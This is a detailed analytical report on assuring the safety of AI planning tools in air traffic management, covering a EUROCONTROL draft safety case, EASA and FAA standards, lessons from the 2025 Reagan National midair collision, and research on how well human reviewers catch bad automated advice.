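- The software must meet SWAL4, the least demanding of four European assurance levels for air traffic software.

This design is sensible for a low-risk use, and its best feature is the fallback. Many errors in a climb rate would be easy to spot, and the old table could replace the prediction at once. An arrival-rate model has no equally good fallback, because the older weather forecast may be wrong about the same fog.

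Some of the supporting argument was weak. Krastev assumed that incorrect predictions for several different flights in a row "cannot occur", because testing would find any design problem that caused them. But a trained model repeats its mistakes. If it mispredicts how a heavily loaded aircraft type climbs on a hot day, it may do so for every such flight that afternoon, and the errors would add up in the same sectors. Krastev had better reason to assume that the old calculation wouldn't fail for all flights, as it had worked for years. However, the model and Curtain shared the same memory and processors, so a model that used up those resources could disable its own fallback. Krastev recognised this risk and required load tests and resource monitoring.

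The case also gave no figure for accuracy, requiring only that learned rates improve the calculated paths "in general" compared with BADA. Krastev argued that nobody could credibly estimate the improvement before operational evaluation, because controllers' instructions, the weather and the aircraft's true weight all affect the actual path. These factors made a precise prediction difficult, but a test on past flights could still have compared the two methods and set a minimum.

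The monitoring plan could also miss small forecast errors across thousands of flights, because such errors might never prompt a report. It would track reported cases of incorrect service, the time taken to correct them, and interruptions caused by too many calculation errors.

The draft's evidence table listed all 18 requirements, but the space for showing how the developers had met each one was marked "to be completed" because EUROCONTROL hadn't yet decided to put the model into operation. The draft is therefore useful as a plan for a safety case but provides no evidence that the model was safe. It also predates EASA's published guidance, so it would be unfair to judge it against the objectives in that guidance.

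Krastev's team noted what controllers and other users might do to limit the effects of a failure, but did not count those actions as mitigation. The FAA's case for SMART takes nearly the opposite approach and relies mostly on the people downstream.

### Who has to assess what

Krastev left out the controllers because EU law requires different assessments from different service providers. When an organisation that provides air traffic control changes its systems, Regulation 2017/373 requires it to make a safety assessment that addresses the risk to aircraft. Providers of other services make a safety support assessment, which has to show that the service will behave as specified, and only as specified, in the stated context.

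Krastev applied the second procedure to the Network Manager's flow management, which is the best available evidence that this procedure covers planning at the European level. A different procedure would presumably apply to a planner inside a control centre. A control provider that installed a learned arrival manager, or changed how its own flow management desk used a forecast, would be changing its own systems and would need a safety assessment.

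The division is logical, since the Network Manager can't know how many extra aircraft a particular sector can handle on a stormy evening. But both assessments can miss a hazard. Suppose the Network Manager specifies a traffic forecast but no limit on its error. The forecast shows 30 flights entering a sector in an hour, and 38 arrive. The Network Manager may have met its specification, while the control provider may have assumed that forecasts were never that far off. To prevent this, the specification needs to state an error limit, and the control provider's assessment needs to show that its sectors can cope with errors up to that limit. Krastev left the threshold for a valid prediction to later tests.

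In the United States, the FAA runs both flow management and air traffic control, so one organisation could assess the whole chain. That should make such gaps easier to close, provided somebody is responsible for the whole chain.

### The current state of the standards

Europe does not yet have a finished set of AI-specific rules that covers an AI planner. EASA published its main proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU's AI Act. Article 108 of the Act brings its requirements into parts of aviation regulation. EASA also wants the framework to be usable later in aviation domains that Article 108 doesn't name.

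According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the regulatory affairs team at the training company CAE describes the first proposal as a set of high-level requirements that don't amend the existing rules for each sector. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that a second proposal was due in 2026 to apply the framework to each aviation domain, but EASA's September 2026 summary of its recent AI work doesn't list one. The second proposal matters more for planners because EASA's terms of reference for this rulemaking list Regulation 2017/373 and the rules on approving air traffic equipment among the laws to amend.

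In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning, and AI built on explicit rules and logic. Comments closed on 12 August, according to *EASA Releases Latest Issue of Its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for Comment* (EASA, 2026). Until the rules are final, EASA offers the concept paper to help developers prepare for approval.

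The industry standard is also late. Since 2019 a joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE, in Europe, and SAE International, in the United States, has been writing guidelines, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983, for developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish them in June 2026, according to its slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). The draft was then open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development. The committee's analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114* page.

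The FAA first published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It sets out principles and future work, and distinguishes models that stop learning before use from models that keep learning in service. But it isn't a standard that somebody could use to approve SMART. The UK Civil Aviation Authority also set out its approach in 2024, in a strategy and a set of principles.

A planner's developer therefore can't yet comply with a finished AI standard, and can't fairly be faulted for not meeting one. The developer can still state a domain, hold back some days for testing and publish an error rate without waiting for ED-324.

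### Gaps between research and approval

Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues found in *HUCAN* that the European projects developing new air traffic tools aren't set up to generate this evidence. They compared EASA's concept paper with the handbook for projects under SESAR, the EU's air traffic research programme. A SESAR project typically takes an idea through several stages of maturity before anyone applies for approval. If the team discovers only then that its data records are inadequate, it may have to redesign the system.

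The SESAR framework has no direct counterpart to learning assurance, which is its most important gap for an AI planner. A project could follow the handbook and produce a good simulation of its benefits without keeping the evidence on data and training that EASA expects. HUCAN also left learning assurance out of its own set of assessment methods and referred readers to existing work.

SESAR and EASA also treat safety differently. SESAR considers it alongside capacity, efficiency and other aims, provided that safety is preserved, while EASA judges technical performance by its effect on safety. A SESAR project might count an arrival-rate forecast with a low average error as a success, but EASA would want to know about the evenings when the forecast was eight landings too high. SESAR is ahead in studying human performance, for which Lanzi and colleagues found that EASA lacked standardised methods.

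They also warn against extending methods designed for models that detect and classify things to newer kinds of AI. This is relevant to the learned decision tools described earlier, such as one trained by reinforcement learning to recommend runways. A developer can usually compare a forecast of landings with what happened, at least on busy evenings. But there may be no single right runway to recommend, and nobody sees what would have happened with a different choice. This makes an error rate on held-back test data much harder to define.

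The project consulted regulators, developers and researchers, who generally supported the comparison. But developers found HUCAN's assessment process hard to apply and asked for practical instructions. This suggests that even teams willing to prepare the evidence may not know how.

### Whether the burden suits a planner

A developer of planning tools could object that this approach is for airborne systems, which provide the most advanced examples. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun warnings and traffic detection as the likely first approvals. A June 2026 US report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, covers applications such as autonomous flight control and collision avoidance.

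Such equipment differs from a planner in ways that affect the value of the evidence. A sign detector has a fixed task, no-entry signs change little from year to year, and many aircraft can carry the same approved version. The traffic a planner handles changes with every new airline schedule, and its developer may want to retrain it each season, which would require much of the evidence to be reviewed again. The detector must also give its warning within seconds, whereas other people handle a planner's output before a mistake in it affects an aircraft.

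The objector can add that the existing process never met this standard. No one has asked a Command Center specialist for a quantified guarantee that their judgement about fog will still be reliable next winter. If a learned forecast is better than the one staff use now, spending a year on documents leaves them with the worse forecast for that year.

EASA answers that the burden should be proportionate, and its interest extends beyond aircraft. EASA slides published by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, list flow management among the uses of AI in air traffic management. Krastev's draft also shows that a case for a minor planning component can be short: one model, one modified program, 18 requirements and a well-tested fallback. After retraining, a developer who has automated the tests can rerun them on each new version at fairly low cost. The comparison with human judgement is a good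 reason to measure the model and human planners on the same evenings before choosing between them.

Proportionality is a convincing reply to the complaint about cost, but it isn't yet a usable rule for planners, because someone still has to decide how much assurance a given forecast needs. EASA lists methods for determining the right assurance levels for air traffic ground equipment as a research need, so it doesn't regard that question as settled.

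How much evidence the model needs also depends on what a bad forecast can do. If controllers can always absorb the extra traffic, an overstated arrival rate causes delay, and EASA's principle would require only light evidence about the model. But if eight extra aircraft over New York can contribute to a loss of separation, it would require much more, even though SMART only gives advice.

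## Whether a bad plan can endanger aircraft

Much of the best evidence on the effects of excess traffic comes from Reagan National airport in Washington. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet, PSA Airlines flight 5342, collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people on board. The accident involved no AI, and poor planning was not its main cause. But for years the airport had been set to accept more landings than its controllers could comfortably handle. Its record is therefore a test of whether the people who carry out a plan can cope with whatever traffic it gives them.

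A planning error could endanger aircraft through a series of steps. Suppose again that a planner forecasts 36 landings an hour at LaGuardia and fog allows only 28. Too many aircraft arrive, so the gaps between them shrink. Controllers work harder to keep them apart and turn to workarounds, such as using a different runway. Each workaround may be safe by itself, but it leaves less room for another mistake, such as a pilot mishearing an instruction. Overdelivery, when more aircraft reach a runway or sector in a given period than the plan allowed, can start the same sequence even if the forecast was right.

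Reagan National provides evidence for every step except the wrong forecast, because its arrival rate came from a table.

### What caused the collision

*Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), lists several causes. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach and failed to review it or act on warnings. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots seeing and avoiding each other. Other causes were the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, high workload in the tower, and the Army's failure to make its pilots aware of altimeter errors.

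The NTSB listed "an unsustainable airport arrival rate" among the contributing factors, along with growing traffic, airline scheduling and a changing mix of aircraft. It found that these had regularly strained the tower's staff and "degraded safety over time".

The helicopter route would have been dangerous at any arrival rate. The Air Current reports that it left only 75 feet of vertical clearance below the jet's path, and Soper notes that a helicopter and an aeroplane had nearly collided in the same place in 2013. The traffic plan affected how often aeroplanes flew that path and how busy the controller was when they did.

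### A rate of 36 landings an hour

According to the NTSB's final report on the accident, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the arrival rate that night was 36 an hour. In May 2023 the Potomac approach facility, which guides arrivals until they are about 5 miles from the airport, had asked the FAA to reduce the rate for those conditions to 32. Its reasons included fuller airline schedules, limited airspace and its inability to schedule arrivals by time. When the FAA reviewed the rate in 2014, the airport's traffic included smaller regional jets and turboprops that could use its shorter runways, but airlines had since switched to larger aircraft, which often needed the main runway.

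The request was unsuccessful. The tower's operations manager told investigators that district management had called it "too political" and told staff to "stand down on the memo".

The FAA's formula for landing rates shows why 36 an hour was too many. When the tower needed extra room, it asked for 4 miles between arrivals so that one aircraft could take off between two landings. If aircraft cross the runway threshold at 130 knots, 4-mile gaps allow about 32 landings an hour, the rate Potomac had requested. At 36 an hour, the gaps are only 3.6 miles. The airport could fit 36 landings an hour with 4-mile gaps only if aircraft flew faster or some landed on another runway. A gap of less than 4 miles could leave no room for a departure, though it did not in itself mean that two aircraft were dangerously close.

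An FAA review already scheduled for the day after the accident reached a similar conclusion. It found a systemic problem with how the rate was calculated, "resulting in over-delivery of aircraft", and noted that three airports with similar runway layouts had rates of only 24 to 28.

Airline schedules concentrated the traffic further. Soper's slides place the bunches of flights at the two ends of a two-hour block, but the final report places them in the middle, which better explains how the airport could exceed its cap of 67 take-offs and landings an hour. If airlines use their 18:00 slots after 18:30 and their 19:00 slots before 19:30, they stay within the cap in both clock hours, but the hour from 18:30 to 19:30 can have far more than 67.

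### From short gaps to runway 33

The FAA's review also found that the gaps between arrivals were shrinking on final approach. When Potomac handed arrivals over to the tower, 90% of them had the agreed 4 miles, but only 60% still did at the runway threshold. Anyone who checked only at the handover would have thought the agreement was working well. Gaps tend to close on final approach because the leading aircraft slows down first, and the review concluded that aircraft needed 5 miles at the handover to have 4 at the runway.

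On the night of the accident, the tower asked for 4-mile gaps from 20:15. Sixteen aircraft arrived between then and the collision at about 20:48, and nine of the gaps were too short, including the one in front of flight 5342. The controller told investigators that the tower "wasn't getting spacing on final". But an hourly count would have shown no overdelivery that evening, because 16 arrivals in 33 minutes is only about 29 an hour, well below the permitted 36. Evenly spaced at 130 knots, the aircraft would have been about 4.5 miles apart. A safety case for a planner that feeds a busy runway needs to include measurements of gaps at the runway or arrivals over a few minutes, as well as hourly totals.

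When gaps between aircraft were short, controllers at Reagan National routinely asked pilots approaching runway 1, the main runway, to circle to runway 33 instead. They called this "offloading". The operations manager said they preferred it to slowing an aircraft, because the queue behind a slow aircraft can spread into Potomac's airspace. That night the crew ahead of flight 5342 declined to switch, but the crew of flight 5342 accepted, and the new approach took them over the helicopter route.

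The workaround also gave the controller and the jet's pilots more to do. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the controller had another aircraft waiting to take off from runway 1, which crosses runway 33. He cleared it for immediate take-off so that it would be past the intersection before flight 5342 landed. On flight 5342, the captain was making a low turn to line up with runway 33 while the first officer had to watch the departing aircraft. When a traffic warning sounded in their cockpit 19 seconds before the collision, they had little time to search for a helicopter against the city lights.

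The controller was busy too. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" with 10 aircraft 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, and he had 12 about 90 seconds before it. He and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions in the last two minutes. About six seconds after the conflict alert went off, he asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet. The NTSB thought asking this took less mental effort than issuing a full safety alert.

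### How far to blame the plan

Arrivals made up only a small part of that workload. Of the controller's 12 aircraft, five were helicopters, which the arrival rate didn't cover, four were aeroplanes on the ground, and three were aeroplanes in the air. The tower had enough staff to give the helicopters their own controller, and the NTSB concluded that it should have done so. That would have left the original controller with seven aircraft, which would probably have helped him more than any reduction in the arrival rate.

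Short gaps were also common and almost always ended in an ordinary landing. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* reports more than 800 take-offs and landings a day on the main runway. If half were landings and 40% of the landings had gaps of less than 4 miles, controllers dealt with about 160 short gaps a day. This rough estimate suggests that any one short gap was very unlikely to lead to an accident.

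When controllers cope with a planning error, the error becomes harder to see, although supporters of SMART could fairly cite this record as evidence that controllers absorb such errors. The operations manager testified that his staff would "just make it work", and that they were "pushing the line" in doing so. FAA checks of the tower had found non-standard radio phrases and missing warnings about nearby helicopters. The NTSB found that the FAA failed to recognise these as signs of a wider problem with traffic volume and flow. A long run without accidents gave managers very little evidence of whether the arrival rate was sustainable.

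The premise therefore holds on most days but not as a general rule. Controllers can usually handle a bad plan, but doing so may use up the attention and room they need when something else goes wrong. At Reagan National, the other hazard was a badly placed helicopter route. At another airport it might be a storm, a radio fault or an inexperienced controller, and a planner's developer can't predict which.

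### Turning the excess into delay

Most planning errors should end in delay, as long as someone holds, diverts or reduces traffic in time. After the collision, the FAA cut Reagan National's arrival rate from 36 to 26, then gradually raised it to 30 (FAA, 2026). It also made airlines cut flights during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, after it saw signs of stress in the system. In both cases, passengers had fewer flights or longer waits, and controllers had less traffic to manage.

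Holding works only if there is somewhere for the aircraft to wait. According to the NTSB, Potomac had difficulty providing 4-mile gaps mainly because its airspace was too small and complex to hold flights bound for Reagan National. Its controllers sometimes opened a gap by turning an aircraft away from the airport and then back, a manoeuvre they called "tromboning". This kept aircraft apart, but presumably required more instructions and attention. A safety case that relies on holding has to show that the airspace has room for it.

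A ground stop takes time to reduce arrivals. Suppose fog reaches LaGuardia at 18:00, all inbound flights take an hour and fifty minutes, and the Command Center immediately stops departures to LaGuardia. Aircraft already in the air will keep arriving at 36 an hour until 19:50, while the runway accepts 28 an hour. By then about 15 aircraft will be waiting, and the last will land about half an hour late.

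Somebody also has to be willing to impose the delay. Reagan National could have accepted fewer flights at any time before the accident, but managers refused to lower the rate, and controllers preferred the workaround that kept traffic moving. Staff using an AI planner would also be tempted to avoid delays on a busy evening, particularly if the planner's forecast suggests that the runway can handle the traffic.

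### What the NTSB asked the FAA to change

Four of the NTSB's recommendations deal directly with traffic flow. They aren't binding, and The Air Current reports that many of the FAA's first replies, published in May 2026, were vague.

| Recommendation | What the NTSB wants | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| A-26-11 | New rules that limit Reagan National's scheduled traffic in 30-minute periods, as at LaGuardia | In May 2026 the FAA said generally that it was evaluating recommendations, some of which would need new rules |
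| A-26-12 | Full use of TBFM, the time-based scheduling tool, at Potomac and the towers it serves | Partly in use since October 2025; the FAA expected full use by March 2026 |
| A-26-13 | A fresh assessment of Reagan National's arrival rate, covering its airspace, airfield, aircraft mix and traffic | Any change will follow an analysis in 2027 |
| A-26-14 | A check of spacing agreements at every tower in Class B and C airspace, which surrounds busier airports, with published results | Reviewing its policies, with no timeline and no commitment to do exactly what the NTSB asked |

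TBFM would have been the easiest of these to have in place before the accident. Potomac had already had the tool for 10 to 12 years, and its controllers had trained on it. According to FAA records, it was left switched off because of "budget constraints and other program priorities." The FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair* shows that Washington Center and its supporting facilities first used it to schedule departures in October 2025, nine months after the collision.

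The published checks in A-26-14 would fill the largest gap in the evidence. The NTSB was concerned that other airports might have the same spacing problem, but its figures cover only Reagan National. If towers elsewhere also get short gaps on 40% of landings, planners everywhere are sending traffic to controllers who have little margin for error. If the figure is nearer 5%, Reagan National was unusual and the premise is more likely to hold at other airports.

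The FAA launched SMART in Washington's airspace in September 2026, before completing the A-26-13 analysis, which will determine whether Reagan National's arrival rate is right. Public descriptions of SMART don't make clear whether it uses that rate. If it does, its advice for the trial's first region depends on a rate the FAA is still reviewing.

### A better planner with the wrong rate

The accident is a good reason for better planning tools. The NTSB concluded that TBFM would reduce controllers' workload by giving Potomac and the tower a steadier flow with more accurate spacing. An American Airlines representative testified that the tool "smooths out the volume" at several of the airline's other hubs. A planner with a longer time horizon might also have shown the evening's bunched arrivals before the flights took off, when moving a few of them by ten minutes would have been easy.

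But the same tool could have done harm with the old arrival rate. If staff had set TBFM to deliver 36 landings an hour to one runway, it would have spaced aircraft crossing the threshold at 130 knots about 3.6 miles apart. The flow would have been smooth, but every gap would have been too short, instead of four in ten. At 30 landings an hour, the gaps would be 4.3 miles. A safety case for the tool therefore has to cover the rate staff enter, including who reviews it and what happens when a facility asks for a lower one.

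A model that learned the rate from past data might have made the mistake harder to spot. Wu and colleagues' method, for example, treats the periods with the most landings as evidence of an airport's capacity. At Reagan National, those periods would probably include evenings when controllers kept up by sending one of every few arrivals to runway 33. The model would then treat a rate that depended on a risky workaround as normal, and the strain on controllers would not show in the landing counts. The developer could avoid this by asking controllers which periods they considered sustainable, or by leaving out periods when they relied heavily on runway 33.

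The FAA can also choose whether to use more accurate planning to give controllers more reliable gaps or to fit in more flights. Bedford told senators in May 2026 that SMART would help the FAA plan around capacity shortages instead of reacting to them, and that SMART and a new system for controllers would help to "safely increase airspace capacity" (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*). If the FAA uses all of the improvement for extra flights, controllers may have no more margin than before, and they will have more aircraft to deal with when a forecast is wrong.

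Bedford also said that the problem before the collision was a failure to act on data rather than a lack of it, and the refusal of the 2023 request supports him. That refusal is also a reason not to expect too much of SMART, because a more accurate forecast would have done little good if managers had rejected it as too political.

### A planner that stops and a planner that is wrong

Planning systems can also fail completely. On 3 April 2018, EUROCONTROL lost ETFMS, the live system its staff use to manage European air traffic on the day. EUROCONTROL initially said that a faulty link between a software test and the live system had deleted the current flight plans. Airlines had to refile their plans, and staff switched to a contingency procedure that reduced the network's capacity by about 10%. EUROCONTROL warned that about half of the day's 29,500 flights could be late, but said that the failure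 did not directly affect air traffic control and had no safety implications.

The UK's air traffic control failure on 28 August 2023 began with a single flight plan. It contained two different waypoints with the same name, and the software that processes flight plans couldn't work out the route through UK airspace. The main system shut itself down, and so did the backup, which ran the same software. Controllers still had about four hours of stored flight data. Staff had to enter further plans by hand, which was much slower, so NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, restricted the number of flights. The failure disrupted more than 700,000 passengers, but NATS said the airspace stayed safe throughout. It also said the software was designed to stop rather than risk giving controllers incorrect data.

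The US ground stop of 13 November 2026 was more serious in one respect, because it involved the equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, network problems reached 17 of the 22 en route centres and disrupted radio communications and radar feeds, though some radio and radar remained available. Operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all of them because of the ground stop.

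Later findings are consistent with the FAA's conclusion, reported by AVweb, that SMART played no part. The contractor, L3Harris, said on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre had worsened the problem (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Bedford, who blames the router's installation, said a day later that the technician had forced the installation through without realising that the fibre line had a fault (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The two explanations differ over who was responsible, but neither involves a planning tool.

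In all three failures, staff could see that something had broken, and they reduced traffic to what the remaining systems could handle. Losing SMART should be easier to manage, since it runs separately from controllers' systems.

The error in Reagan National's arrival rate was much less obvious. Nothing stopped working, the number looked normal, and it stayed in use for 20 months after Potomac asked for a lower one. A wrong forecast from an AI planner would not set off an alarm either, so the main protection before departure is a person who doubts the forecast.

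## Whether human review catches a bad plan

At 16:00, a flow manager receives an AI planner's proposal to accept 36 landings an hour at LaGuardia from 18:00. If fog is going to cut the rate to 28, rejecting the proposal now would prevent a queue of arriving aircraft. But her review is a safeguard only if she has time to examine the proposal, the competence to judge it, information that doesn't come from the planner, a workable alternative and real freedom to refuse. If any of these is missing, her approval is weak evidence that the plan is safe.

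### What a reviewer needs

The same conditions apply to a controller who has a minute or less to judge advice about two aircraft, but the ones that are hard to meet are different.

| Condition | Flow manager, two hours ahead | Controller, seconds or minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes, unless many proposals arrive together | Often too little to ask why the tool gave this advice |
| Independent information | A second weather forecast, if she has one | Radar, pilots' replies and, in a tower, the view outside |
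| Competence | Knowing when the forecast tends to be wrong | Being able to separate the aircraft without the tool |
| Workable alternative | A lower rate, another route or a ground stop | A turn, a new altitude or an aborted landing, if there is room |
| Freedom to refuse | Airlines and managers may want traffic to keep moving | The controller issues the instruction, but may be blamed for the result |

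The flow manager has more time than the controller to check the AI's advice, but less evidence to check it against. A controller can see whether an aircraft is approaching too fast, but nobody can observe fog two hours in advance. The extra time helps mainly if the flow manager can use it to consult a forecast from another source.

She also has less than two hours to review a plan made two hours ahead. If she receives the plan for 18:00 arrivals at 16:00, a Chicago flight that needs an hour and fifty minutes must take off at 16:10. If she takes longer than ten minutes, she will already be committed to part of the plan because the first flights will have departed.

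Some of the best information that reviewers can get independently of the planner may be local. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives an air traffic example that includes failures caused by a tool lacking information the controller has. A local manager might know, for example, that a sector is about to change shifts. The framework also warns that automation can disrupt how people coordinate through shared displays and records, so an AI planner could cut reviewers off from what their colleagues know.

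Competence includes knowing where a tool is unreliable. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of UK controllers, found that their work was safe even though their tools weren't dependable in all circumstances. Controllers learned where to trust each tool by using it every day and comparing experiences with colleagues. Flow managers could learn an AI planner's limits the same way, but more slowly, because serious errors should be rare and the result of each decision appears hours later. Some of what they learned would also go out of date whenever the developer retrained the model.

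The right to refuse can also be too narrow. At Reagan National, the right to reject individual recommendations wouldn't have helped staff much, because they objected to the arrival rate, which was an official setting.

### How review fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this bias can lead people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice. A flow manager might miss a closed runway because the AI planner gave no warning, or accept a plan for 36 landings an hour despite a worrying weather report.

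The safety report describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when correcting it took extra work. They were annotating data, not managing air traffic, but a poorly designed review of traffic plans could have the same effect. If accepting a reroute takes one click and refusing it takes a written explanation, the procedure favours acceptance.

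Loss of practice is harder to measure, because skills may fade over months while most experiments last a few hours. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) studied a more immediate effect in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. Participants in a simulated air traffic task had to step in when automation failed to resolve a conflict, and those who had been using the more extensive automation were slower to do so. The task was tactical, and the result shows slower takeover rather than lost skill. A flow manager who rarely sets an arrival rate herself could lose skill and also be slower to take over.

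Alert fatigue sets in when people receive so many warnings, most of them unimportant, that they stop paying attention. An AI planner could cause it by switching between two arrival rates whenever the fog forecast shifts slightly. By the fourth switch of the afternoon, a manager may approve the new rate without checking why it changed.

Reviewers may also miss an error because their own information contains it. Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability*, come closest to testing this. In a simulated conflict detection task with 192 participants, one form of automation highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict and another resolved the conflicts. The automation failed once. The researchers compared several groups with people who had only the resolver:

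- When the resolver failed but the highlighting still worked, participants noticed 23.6 seconds sooner, and the share who missed the failure was 8 percentage points lower.
- When the resolver and the highlighting failed together, the share who missed it was 15 points higher.
- When people had only the highlighting and it failed, the share who missed it was 42 points higher.

A second source of information helped participants when it was right and harmed their performance when it was wrong, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. The experiment tested conflicts between aircraft, not traffic plans, but a manager who checks an AI planner's proposal on a weather display that uses the same forecast is in a similar position to the participants whose two aids failed together.

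### Experiments with flow and conflict advice

Controllers rarely review advice about separation in their everyday work. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) notes that their current tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but do not suggest what to do. Most of the evidence on such review therefore comes from simulations.

The most relevant traffic flow experiment is an older FAA study, *Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017). It gave 16 volunteers four minutes to reroute five flights around severe weather. Each flight had six possible routes, which the researchers scored for weather, congestion and delay. Participants could look up the details of any route, but each lookup took three seconds. They were also interrupted 8 times in the easy scenarios and 20 times in the busy ones to report overloaded sectors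 or deal with messages.

In most scenarios, a tool recommended either one route or three. A reliable single recommendation was the best route for four flights out of five, while an unreliable one was only the second or third best.

Poor advice did the most damage when participants were busy. When their workload was low, they had time to look up other routes and make up for most of the tool's weakness. Before the trials, the researchers had told half of the participants in which situations the tool would be unreliable. The warning made no difference when workload was low, but under high workload the warned participants outscored the others. A planner's developer could apply this finding with little effort by telling flow managers which runway configurations or kinds of weather the model handles badly.

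These results support the idea that people with time can improve on mediocre advice, but they don't show whether flow managers would catch dangerous advice. The volunteers had no flow management experience, and even the tool's bad recommendations were usable routes. After every scenario, the volunteers also saw which routes would have scored higher. Flow managers almost never get that feedback, because nobody flies the rejected plan. Woroch and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with flow managers of varying experience, who might use the tool differently.

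*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) summarises two studies of how professional controllers responded to advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. In one, researchers recorded how each of 36 controllers solved conflicts, then showed them advice modelled on their own style, the group's average or a calculated optimum. Controllers responded better to advice that matched the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft. More detailed explanations had no overall effect on their responses. Some controllers rejected valid solutions because the solutions didn't fit their own strategy.

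*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying…* (2015) describes earlier experiments in which researchers showed controllers their own past solutions as if a machine had produced them. The controllers rejected 25%. This shows that controllers can refuse a machine's advice, but their refusals may reflect taste, inconsistency or distrust of automation as well as real errors in the advice.

In the other study that Cocchioni and colleagues summarize, the 21 participants (11 professional controllers and 10 students) considered explanations more useful for planning than for decisions under time pressure. This is one advantage of a longer time horizon. But an explanation such as "36 landings, because the chance of fog is 10%" helps only if the reviewer has some reason to doubt the 10%.

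Sanchez Hernandez, Ayo and Panagiotakopoulos surveyed 34 experts in 2021, including controllers and airport operations specialists, for *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI) Framework for Improving Trust*. The experts' stated trust in AI didn't depend on whether a tool was for planning or tactical use, even though people might be less wary of planning advice because its effects are further away. They might behave differently at work than their survey answers suggest.

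Woroch and colleagues cite an experiment on resolving air traffic conflicts in which even an "unreliable" tool, right 80% of the time, led to better results than no tool. A reviewer who misses some errors may therefore still produce better plans with an AI planner than without one. That would be an improvement on average, but a safety case must also identify which errors get through.

### Testing the tool and its users together

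Testing a model on past data and then training its users separately would miss most of these effects. In Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers argue that organisations should evaluate algorithms and their users at the same time, and test how people respond when the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026), in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation*, offer a detailed way to do this. Stroeve and Everdij work at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), and the framework came out of the HUCAN project. It covers ten performance areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, and societal and environmental sustainability. Assessors repeat a seven-step cycle as the design matures:

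1. Set the objectives, the scope and the criteria for acceptable performance.
2. Describe the whole working system, including people, procedures and other equipment.
3. List conditions that vary, from unusual wind to a distracted controller.
4. Build critical scenarios from those conditions.
5. Assess each performance area in those scenarios.
6. Combine the results, rating each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, or giving a range if the evidence is uncertain.
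7. Improve the assessment where the uncertainty is too great for a decision.

Stroeve and colleagues examined the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), a prototype for tower controllers at Alicante, a single-runway airport in Spain. A learned model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and a conventional optimiser proposes an order for landings and take-offs. They place ISA in EASA's Level 2, although the controller keeps full authority. The airport has not put ISA into operation.

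A controller accepts ISA's new order by following it and rejects it by clearing aircraft in a different order. The changed entries blink on the display for ten seconds, and the new order stays there if the controller does nothing.

This design leads to one of the critical scenarios. A landing aircraft is first in the sequence, and ISA determines that there is time for another aircraft to take off before it. Something near the runway distracts the controller, who misses the blinking. The controller later looks back at the display and clears the departure, but by then the landing aircraft is so close that its crew has to abort the landing. The controller had full authority to refuse the clearance, but nobody reviewed the change.

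As one of several methods for examining ISA, the team held a one-day hazard workshop in which six people, including three tower controllers, worked through ways ISA or its users could fail. They considered a false alert more serious than a missed one because it could produce a dangerous sequence, and they recommended testing whether controllers would notice. The controllers also suggested using ISA only intermittently, to keep up their skills and avoid complacency.

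In spring 2025, eight controllers with 3 to 17 years of experience tried ISA in a full tower simulator, with traffic reaching 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They liked its explanations and found its alerts useful as an extra safety net. They also thought it was somewhat conservative, and some wanted more time to react to its proposals.

None of this shows that controllers would catch ISA's mistakes. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that detection of its errors "has yet to be tested". By the end of the hazard workshop, the participants felt able to compensate for ISA's failures, but they had only discussed them. The final ratings reflect this doubt, with safety rated as possibly acceptable or only tolerable, and responsibility and liability as possibly unacceptable, partly because a controller could be liable after following bad advice.

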